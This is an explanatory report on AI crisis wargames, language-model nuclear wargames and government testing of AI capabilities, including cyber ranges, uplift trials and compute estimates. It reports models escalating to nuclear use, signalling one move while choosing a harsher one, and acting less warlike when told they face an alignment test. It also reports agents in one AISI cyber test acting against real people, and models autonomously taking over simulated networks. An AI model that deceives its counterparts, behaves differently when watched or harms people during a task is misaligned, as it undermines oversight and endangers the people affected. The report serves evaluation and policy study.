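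About half of the games took place in Britain, and most players were European or American. They tended to portray China as consistent and careful about safety. Partly because of this, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in an AI race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Western players' ideas of how Chinese leaders behave are limited evidence for such a big conclusion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, and that confidence did not guarantee accuracy in either.

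Similar doubts apply to how the games handled American elections. Dice rolls determined the results, with allowance for events such as unrest or a bad economy, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted international agreements. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that the AI race was very sensitive to changes of power in Washington and that real events were bearing this out. But even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The games still make it plausible that an agreement that depends on one president's goodwill is fragile, whichever party comes next.

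The records are also incomplete, because facilitators filled in a standard form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, the three main facilitators each listed what they had learned, then grouped their answers with a fourth author's help. All three had helped design the game and had exchanged lessons over the years, so their opinions are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this. The words "often" and "usually" in their account are based on the facilitators' memories rather than a count.

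The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, partly to shake players' confidence and partly to keep world politics recognisable. Actual progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than to their estimates.

### Exercises that fed a forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a prediction, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The writers worked through the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. Later they added a more hopeful ending that begins from roughly the same situation.

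This is a sensible way to improve a story, but it does less to make the story accurate. The exercises can show what people will choose when they accept certain assumptions about AI, but those assumptions need support from elsewhere. Citing the exercises as confirmation of *AI 2027*, or the other way round, would also be circular, because one helped to produce the other.

The writers had to choose a single date for the scenario, too. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so a government needs to prepare for later dates as well.

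### What the two kinds of game have in common

Crisis exercises and race games work very differently, so a result found in both deserves some attention. The table compares the RAND exercises, including the European ones, with Intelligence Rising.

| Common result | Crisis exercises | Intelligence Rising | What the design may have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments respond late | Players lacked thresholds, plans and means of shutting systems down | Policies mostly reacted to AI already in use | Crises begin without warning, and progress in the race game is fast |
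| Governments depend on companies | Officials could not check developers' claims or analyse AI quickly | Companies hid research from the American government | Designers gave companies the best AI, as in reality |
| Cooperation with China is valuable but hard to improvise | All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel | Last-minute agreements usually failed | Robot Insurgency gives both countries a common enemy, and the race game rewards power |
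| Fear of coming second encourages force | Belief in a first-mover advantage went with aggressive advice in Two Moonshots | The runner-up often attacked | Both games start from rivalry between the United States and China |

The second result looks the most solid because it does not depend on how China behaves or how fast AI improves. A government can also check it by asking whether it employs anyone who could test a new model next week. The fourth result depends most on the game's design. Two Moonshots opened with news of a Chinese AGI programme, so players could not avoid it. A version in which intelligence agencies disagreed about whether China was racing would be a fairer test, especially since Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing.

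Late responses fall somewhere in between. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months in the future, and Intelligence Rising runs at a faster pace than its designers forecast. If either game had given the players ten quiet years, the governments would probably have looked more competent. But recent progress has made fast scenarios easier to defend, and the European players lost time arguing about thresholds, which they could have settled in any year.

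Donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI helped fund both RAND's centre and Intelligence Rising, and both recruited many players who already worked on AI policy. Five of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members take these risks very seriously. Players may therefore have brought the same ideas about AI races and rogue AI to both kinds of game.

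The two kinds of game differ most on cooperation. In Robot Insurgency, where AI has become an enemy of every country, all four groups wanted to work with China. In Intelligence Rising, where players compete for the most advanced AI until it is deployed, those who promised to cooperate usually cheated. Governments may find it easy to agree once an AI has attacked them all, but very hard in the years before, when an agreement could still prevent the attack. That would be a good reason to set up the back channel early and limit it at first to accidents, which neither side wants. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because RAND's players only had to recommend cooperation, and the game had no Chinese team that could refuse it.

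### What nobody has tested

The largest gap is the lack of Chinese officials among the players. American analysts and European students can imagine how Beijing would respond to a call about rogue AI agents, but they may all make the same mistakes. Nationality made a difference in the nuclear game that Schneider's team ran on two continents, even though the players represented fictional countries. Serving Chinese officials might be unwilling to play, or might tailor their moves to the audience, but retired officials and scholars would be a reasonable substitute. Organisers could run Robot Insurgency separately in Washington and Beijing, with each group playing its own government, and compare what each would ask of the other in the first hour. Even a single pair of runs would be useful if it showed that each group assumed the other country had launched the attack.

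The RAND exercises also lack an AI opponent that can react to the players. The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency follow a script, so if the government is about to isolate a data centre, they cannot notice and move elsewhere. A human team playing the agents could do that, though it would have to guess at the motives and abilities of a kind of AI no one has encountered. The players were aware of this problem and asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's psychology, partly so that they could try to communicate with it.

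The response capabilities that players listed are also untested. Players said they wanted rapid attribution, but no run has tested whether having it would improve their decisions. Smith and colleagues propose to test such capabilities in later runs by letting some players analyse and trace the attack quickly, or by giving them a scenario with better-protected infrastructure. They may also give players a finished playbook to criticise. If groups with fast attribution still spent the two hours arguing about whether to trust it, the government would learn that it needed an agreed standard of proof as much as better analysts.

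## Wargames played by language models

RAND needed about a dozen people for each run of Robot Insurgency and reported only four runs. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play such a game hundreds of times, and they start each game with no memory of the last. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes Snow Globe, a free program that lets AI, people or both carry out every stage of a text-based wargame, from preparing the scenario to analysing the results. One of its first simulated games was a tabletop exercise about an AI incident.

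Models also give researchers more control. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) point out that human players differ in background and in how they feel on the day. Accounting for all these variables would take more games than even a well-funded organisation could stage. With models, a researcher can change one sentence of the briefing and keep everything else the same. Models can also write out their reasons before each move, which gives the researcher a complete transcript, although the written reasons may not have caused the move.

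A large number of runs can be misleading, though. If one model plays a game 1,000 times, a ministry will know precisely how often that model, with that briefing, chooses each option. But the runs are weaker evidence of what governments would do, because they all share one model's tendencies. The approximation for human games that share a facilitator applies here too. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 runs provide about as much information as five independent ones, and increasing the number to 10,000 would add almost nothing.

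### Payne's nuclear crisis tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a fight for a regime's survival. A turn went as follows:

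1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of them but no numbers showing how severe each one was.
4. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one, to represent an accident, and only the side responsible learned that it was accidental.

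The table shows how far each model went. The percentages are out of the 14 times each model played a side, counting its game against itself twice, so 7 percent is one case.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
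| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned an already extreme choice into the worst one available. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

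GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons once in six tries and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it used them every time and won six of eight games. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one test may be dangerous in another. He acknowledges, however, that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could have contributed.

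The evidence of deception is mixed. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but most of its more aggressive moves went further than it had signaled. In the main example of GPT-5.2's cunning, the model appeared restrained for 18 turns and then launched a devastating strike, but it had publicly announced an expanded nuclear campaign that turn and chose the move it announced. The accident rule then made the strike worse. Its opponent was unprepared because earlier threats had not been carried out. A model that simply became more aggressive as the deadline approached would have produced the same record.

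### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models struggle to de-escalate because of the text they are trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and strategists have written much less about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts in private meetings, and the models probably never see the records.

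League and Dawson got a different result from their own game, in which a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had become a military crisis. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

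League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. The two explanations are compatible, since a goal may give the model a reason to escalate while its training text influences how it pursues that goal. Training text alone would not explain why only the third version led to nuclear use.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's players, theirs at first had no assigned goals and could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. A menu that lists nuclear strikes may itself make them more likely. Researchers could separate the effects of goals and menus by running four versions of one game, with and without an assigned goal and with and without a menu. A hundred runs of each would give the rate of nuclear use for a particular model to within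 about ten percentage points. Four hundred games would be a huge undertaking with human players but are feasible with models.

Other changes to the instructions also affect escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion, while a prompt that stressed norms greatly reduced escalation. But "escalation" in that game included hostile rhetoric and economic pressure, so the escalation rates are not comparable with Payne's.

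This line of research began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which found that five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Newer models can bluff and often forecast a rival's move accurately, but they still escalate readily under some instructions. The games differ too much to show whether models have become more or less prone to escalate since 2024.

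### An AI playing Russia in the Arctic

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model, which played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The game covered about 24 hours in five turns.

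The institute instructed the model how much weight to give different Russian institutions and had it balance strategic goals against the risk of escalation. The model had to produce a single national decision each turn. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged video of the boarding and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés disagreed about whether to keep up the pressure or hold back to avoid losing the argument in public.

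The attachés and outside experts on Russia found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic, but they were less convinced by the model's calm. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, whereas the experts expected more volatility and personal brinkmanship from the Kremlin. Some players also thought the model kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did.

Wolfe traces part of this caution to the prompt, which penalised escalation and did not describe Vladimir Putin's personality. The result is almost the opposite of Payne's, and the instructions could explain much of both results. Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader, with triggers for disproportionate action. That might make the opponent more realistic, but the AI would then be acting out the designers' theory of Putin, and if that theory were wrong, the attachés would be practising against an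 inaccurate version of him.

The test was one game, and no human team played Russia in the same scenario for comparison. The experts could not judge whether Russia would have made the same moves, only whether the moves seemed typical of Russia.

### How AI would behave as an adviser

Games like these can lead people to confuse how human leaders would behave in a crisis with how AI systems would behave if officials asked them for advice. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data on the models but very little on people, and that treating such games as wargames is a category error.

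The question about advisers matters in practice because governments are adopting AI quickly. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders who keep that promise could still rely on an AI's summary of the options. Scale AI and CSIS, an American think tank, have created a benchmark that asks models nuclear-policy questions. Answering these is closer to an adviser's work than commanding one side in a game.

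A test may still not show what a model would recommend in a real crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power and varied only the language of the prompt. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. An official in an emergency would not present the decision as a game, so a model that gave a recommendation in the study might refuse to give one.

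*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that every model in the study became less warlike when told that the purpose was to test its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend. The researchers do not take this as proof of deception. But a ministry that announces a safety test before asking its questions may get more peaceful answers than its officials will get when they later use the model.

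Even a perfect record of a model's advice would not show how officials use it. A mildly biased adviser that experienced officials trusted could do more harm than an aggressive one they ignored. A better experiment would randomly give AI advisers to some human teams but not others, then compare the teams' decisions.

### Whether models choose as people do

Before using AI players to learn about human leaders, researchers need to know whether the two make similar choices. Payne notes that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an earlier game about a crisis between the United States and China.

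*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) made a more recent comparison using four simulations written for students at American universities. The simulations were about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round, each from a list of three to six options. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, received the same briefings and options.

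In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time, and Gemini's choices were the closest. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. This was little or no better than chance, since picking at random from three to six options would match the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time.

Part of the fall in agreement came from the wildfire simulation having only one round. Models and students agreed most about the wildfire, so it raised the first-round figures without affecting the second. It is also unclear how much agreement to expect, because another group of students might not have matched the first group very often either. Adding the students' choices to the models' lowered overall agreement only from 0.41 to 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the students differed from the models only a little more than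 the models differed from each other.

Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices fell in the middle of the range. All six models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk. GPT-5.2 escalated relatively little, but it had used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with a deadline, so either study alone would be a misleading guide to its behavior.

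Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better imitation would solve the problem, arguing that even a model that could mirror human decision-making would not capture how weird people are. This matters most when a crisis depends on one unusual leader. A model that reproduces the most common choice of a hundred officials could be very accurate on average and still be wrong about that leader.

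### The demand for a safety case

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no game involving language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper is about open-ended games, in which a model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. It names five failure modes. In a game about Mitre's million-programmers call, they could look like this:

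- Decision laundering: officials have already decided to delay the new model's release, and cite the game as independent support.
- Adjudication opacity: the AI adjudicator rules that the laboratory gives in, and nobody can find out why.
- Role collapse: the model playing Beijing stops representing Chinese interests and starts to sound like a helpful assistant.
- Escalation-through-adjudication: Washington asks for a short delay, the adjudicator describes this as a seizure of the laboratory, and Beijing responds to a seizure that nobody ordered.
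- Failure of strategic imagination: every run uses moves that are familiar from published writing, and none includes the one that a real rival would make.

Matlin thinks that ordinary benchmarks cannot show that a model is safe for this work, and that the proper use of open-ended games today is to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions. A game can reveal faults in such a system, but finding none is not enough to show that the system is safe.

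Governments have not held human wargames to this standard. The SIGMA games on Vietnam, for example, depended heavily on a control team's assumptions. The argument for being stricter with AI is that a thousand runs and a neat percentage can look like much stronger evidence than a discussion among 15 people, even if one hidden assumption determined the result of every run. For the million-programmers game, a safety case might have to show that the main result holds when the wording, model or adjudicator changes, and that an outsider can inspect every ruling.

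People who use such games to explore rather than predict can reasonably defend the practice. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes matching the checks to the claim. An exploratory finding should be tested to see whether it depends on the prompt, the model or the random numbers used in a run. A claim about what caused a result must also hold up under other plausible designs, and a policy claim needs even broader and more precise testing. Under this rule, a planner could take a strange result to experts as a question without first proving that it is likely.

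Repeating a game many times helps planners explore rare outcomes. If an outcome occurs in 1 percent of runs, ten games have about a 10 percent chance of producing it, while 500 games have a 99 percent chance. Planners would then have to find that outcome in the transcripts. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, so 500 of similar length would produce nearly 19 million, and planners would probably need another model to read them. More runs also cannot reveal a move that the model would never make.

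AI can also help with wargames played by people. Panda and Reddie suggest using it to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and look for patterns in the notes afterwards. War Room (2026) reports that a few seminars at the US Army War College have used language models to speed up adjudication. A questionable ruling matters less in teaching, because the instructor can discuss it with the class.

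When a government uses a language model to prepare for an AI crisis, the model's lack of information about how that government works may be a bigger limitation than its tendency to escalate. In the pandemic exercises, officials discovered that they disagreed about who was in charge. A model playing the health department would have only the department's published responsibilities to work from, so it might not reveal such a disagreement. It could still generate 50 difficult versions of the laboratory's call overnight for officials to work through the next morning.

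## Assessing what AI systems can do, at home and abroad

If a laboratory tells the government that it has a million AI programmers, officials have to find out whether that is true. The players in Two Moonshots, one of RAND's crisis exercises, wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies that do some of this work. CAISI, part of the federal standards agency NIST, has since added "Super Intelligence" to its name. Its testing agreements with companies are voluntary, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so a laboratory could refuse to let it test an unreleased model.

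### From a threat to a judgement

Testers start with a threat and look for a task similar enough to be informative. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

1. Threat: an attacker who already has access to a company's network tells an AI model to take over the rest of it, and the model does so without further help.
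2. Task: AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with a planted route of 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.
3. Score: the model made ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). It completed 22 steps on average, and all 32 in three attempts.
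4. Judgement: AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The average of 22 steps is a little misleading. Three attempts reached step 32, so the other seven averaged fewer than 18. An attacker who can keep trying will care more about the three complete successes. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83 percent. But with only ten attempts to estimate that rate from, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

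The hardest step is moving from the score to the judgement, because the simulation was easier to attack than many real networks. It had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to networks that resembled the simulated one.

AISI then built harder networks, including one with stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into this network on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its true success rate between 74 and 100 percent (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had expected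 the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

Even this network was easier than AISI intended. Zorz notes that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience. That seems sensible, because organisations need time to improve their security and the next model may be able to reach protected systems without such a misconfiguration.

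### Why a score is a lower bound

A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed under other conditions. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget might have got further. Pruet and colleagues point out that models can do many tasks only when they have enough computing power to think them through. Results also depend on how the instructions are worded. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt that its developer had supplied. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

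Mythos Preview initially failed on a second AISI network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower and finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so the success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement.

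The lower bound applies only to the tested task, and real-world work may be harder. A score can also be too high if the model saw the answers during training or found a way to cheat. Testers therefore keep some tasks secret and read the transcripts of successful runs. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for such tests are only beginning to emerge.

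Forecasting from scores is even riskier. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI calls this an inexact predictor, because models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 months, and the spring 2026 models then exceeded even the faster trend. Over two years, task length would grow 8-fold at the older rate and 34-fold at the newer one, so a ministry that planned with the older figure would prepare for much weaker models.

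Tests of dangerous abilities can also do harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people, and resumed most testing around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that relies on one testing body could lose its best source of information during a crisis.

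### Uplift trials

For some threats, what a model helps a person do matters more than what it can do alone. Even if a model can answer every question in a virology exam, a person still has to do the lab work, such as keeping cells alive. Researchers measure how much a model helps directly in uplift trials, in which they randomly assign people to do the same task with or without AI and compare how many in each group succeed.

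*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They attempted tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

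This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect. People with AI also did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6.

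The trial ran in summer 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, when companies were already selling better models. If an AI company contacts a government a month before a release, there is not enough time for a trial like this. Governments could keep a laboratory, trained staff and an approved procedure ready, so that a new trial needed only volunteers. They could also run faster trials of single steps, such as planning an experiment, although these would show less about whether people could complete the whole task. NIST is collecting comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

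The trial also tested novices rather than trained biologists. A model that does little for novices could still help a trained biologist past one difficult step, so a government worried about hostile states would want to test trained biologists.

### Testing a rival's released models

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so American officials can download and test them without asking permission. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on servers it controlled. It first reproduced some of the developer's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

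To compare models across many tests, CAISI assigns each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and takes the model's chance of solving the task to be 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)). It finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, CAISI scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

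CAISI then found that DeepSeek's model was similar in ability to GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek's model scored 96 or 97 percent, close to GPT-5.5's scores, because the questions had become too easy to separate the two models. On a private test of translating programs into other computer languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's.

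AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives another estimate, for hacking only, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The table's figure for GLM-5.2 is the number of months between its release and that of the American model it matched.

| Source | What it compared | Estimated gap |
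|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | V4 Pro, tests chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |

A single figure for "the gap" therefore means little without the name of the model and the kind of work. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in tests of designing web pages and apps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the effect on Silicon Valley. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best American models at hacking. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared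 with 28.5 for the American models. In 41 tests based on flaws in the Chrome browser's software, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

However, Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones once in ten attempts. A strategist comparing two countries would care most that the model was far behind, but the owner of a small company with poor security would care most that it could break in and that anyone would soon be able to download it.

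The danger can also grow while the gap stays the same. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest open model, released in October, matched an Anthropic model from June on three better-defended networks. The gap was still around four months, but the models on both sides of it had improved a great deal.

### Counting a rival's chips

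In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. CAISI's later measurements suggest the prediction was premature. But the commentary mainly argued that comparing models misses America's advantage in total computing power, which determines how many copies of a model a country can run.

Outsiders can estimate the computing power of a data centre from its electricity supply and cooling equipment, some of which satellites can photograph. A site that can deliver 100 megawatts to its chips can run 100,000 of them if each needs one kilowatt. Analysts usually convert the chip count into a common unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the H100, an Nvidia chip, and divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's. If the chips in the example are 40 percent as fast, the site has the computing power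 of 40,000 H100s. If they also need 1.5 kilowatts each, that falls to fewer than 27,000, so misidentifying the chips can distort the estimate as much as misjudging the building.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

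In separate work on chip production, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia would then produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

These are estimates for one site and one manufacturer. Chinese companies also use foreign chips and can rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless the companies that sell it have to identify their customers.

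Neither testing a rival's downloadable models nor counting its chips reveals what its unreleased models can do. A downloaded model shows only the minimum its developer can achieve. The number of chips roughly limits how large a model the developer could train and how many copies it could run, but a better algorithm or a stolen American model would raise that limit with the same number of chips. The December 2026 cryptography findings came from unreleased models, and the US government learned of them because the companies told it. It can hardly expect a laboratory in Beijing to do the same, so it would need spies, intercepted messages or people willing to talk.

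### How estimates of rivals' weapons went wrong

American intelligence agencies have faced this problem before, and they have made large errors in both directions.

| What they estimated | Estimate | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the first Soviet atomic bomb (CIA, July 1948) | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | 29 August 1949 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles ready in mid-1961 (National Intelligence Estimate, August 1960) | 50 according to the army and navy, 150 according to the CIA, 200 according to the air force | About 4 |
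| Iraq's stock of chemical weapons agents (National Intelligence Estimate, October 2002) | 100 to 500 tonnes | No significant stock |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, nearly four years before the date the CIA thought most likely. Three weeks after the test, an intelligence memorandum of 20 September still gave that date as mid-1953. Analysts had assumed that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet programme back. They did not know how much ore it was getting from Eastern Europe and Central Asia, or how much Klaus Fuchs had revealed about the bomb's design.

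American estimates of the Soviet missile force were far too high. Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts relied heavily on what its factories could produce, and Nikita Khrushchev was boasting that they turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed "missile gap". By September 1961, pictures from the first spy satellites had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The military services' estimates also largely matched their interests. The air force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, had the highest estimate.

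In both Soviet cases, analysts could not see the weapons, so they inferred them from the inputs. They underestimated the bomb programme because the Soviet Union had inputs they didn't know about, and overestimated the missile force because Soviet factories were not being used as they assumed. Estimates of AI capability based on chips could go wrong in the same ways. An analyst might miss a stolen model, or assume that a huge data centre is training a secret military system when it is mostly used to run video recommendations.

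Analysts who have underestimated a rival can overcorrect and overestimate it the next time. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much further along than American intelligence agencies had believed. This made analysts more willing to assume in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons again. Officials who were surprised by Kimi K3 might likewise overestimate what the next Chinese model can do.

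Three famous failures don't show how often such estimates go wrong, but they suggest that leaders should ask for each agency's figure instead of an agreed average. The army and navy's estimate of 50 missiles was also much too high, but a president who saw it next to the air force's 200 would at least have known that the estimates were very uncertain.

### Net assessment

A president who knew exactly what a rival's AI could do would still need a net assessment to judge who had the advantage. Net assessment compares rivals' strengths and weaknesses and considers how the rivals are likely to interact. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's net assessment office from 1973 to 2015, argued that American bombers were valuable partly because they led the Soviet Union to spend enormous sums on air defence.

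Suppose two countries download the same model and use it to look for flaws in each other's computer systems. The model finds 1,000 exploitable flaws in each country. Country A repairs 90 percent of its flaws before anyone can use them, and country B repairs half. That leaves 100 flaws in A and 500 in B, so A has five times as many ways to attack B as B has to attack A. But if A runs its hospitals, banks and power stations online while B still does much of this on paper, each flaw might do ten times as much damage in A. A's 100 flaws would then matter as much as 1,000 in B, giving B the advantage. These numbers are invented, but testing the model would not reveal how many flaws each country would repair or how much damage the rest could do.

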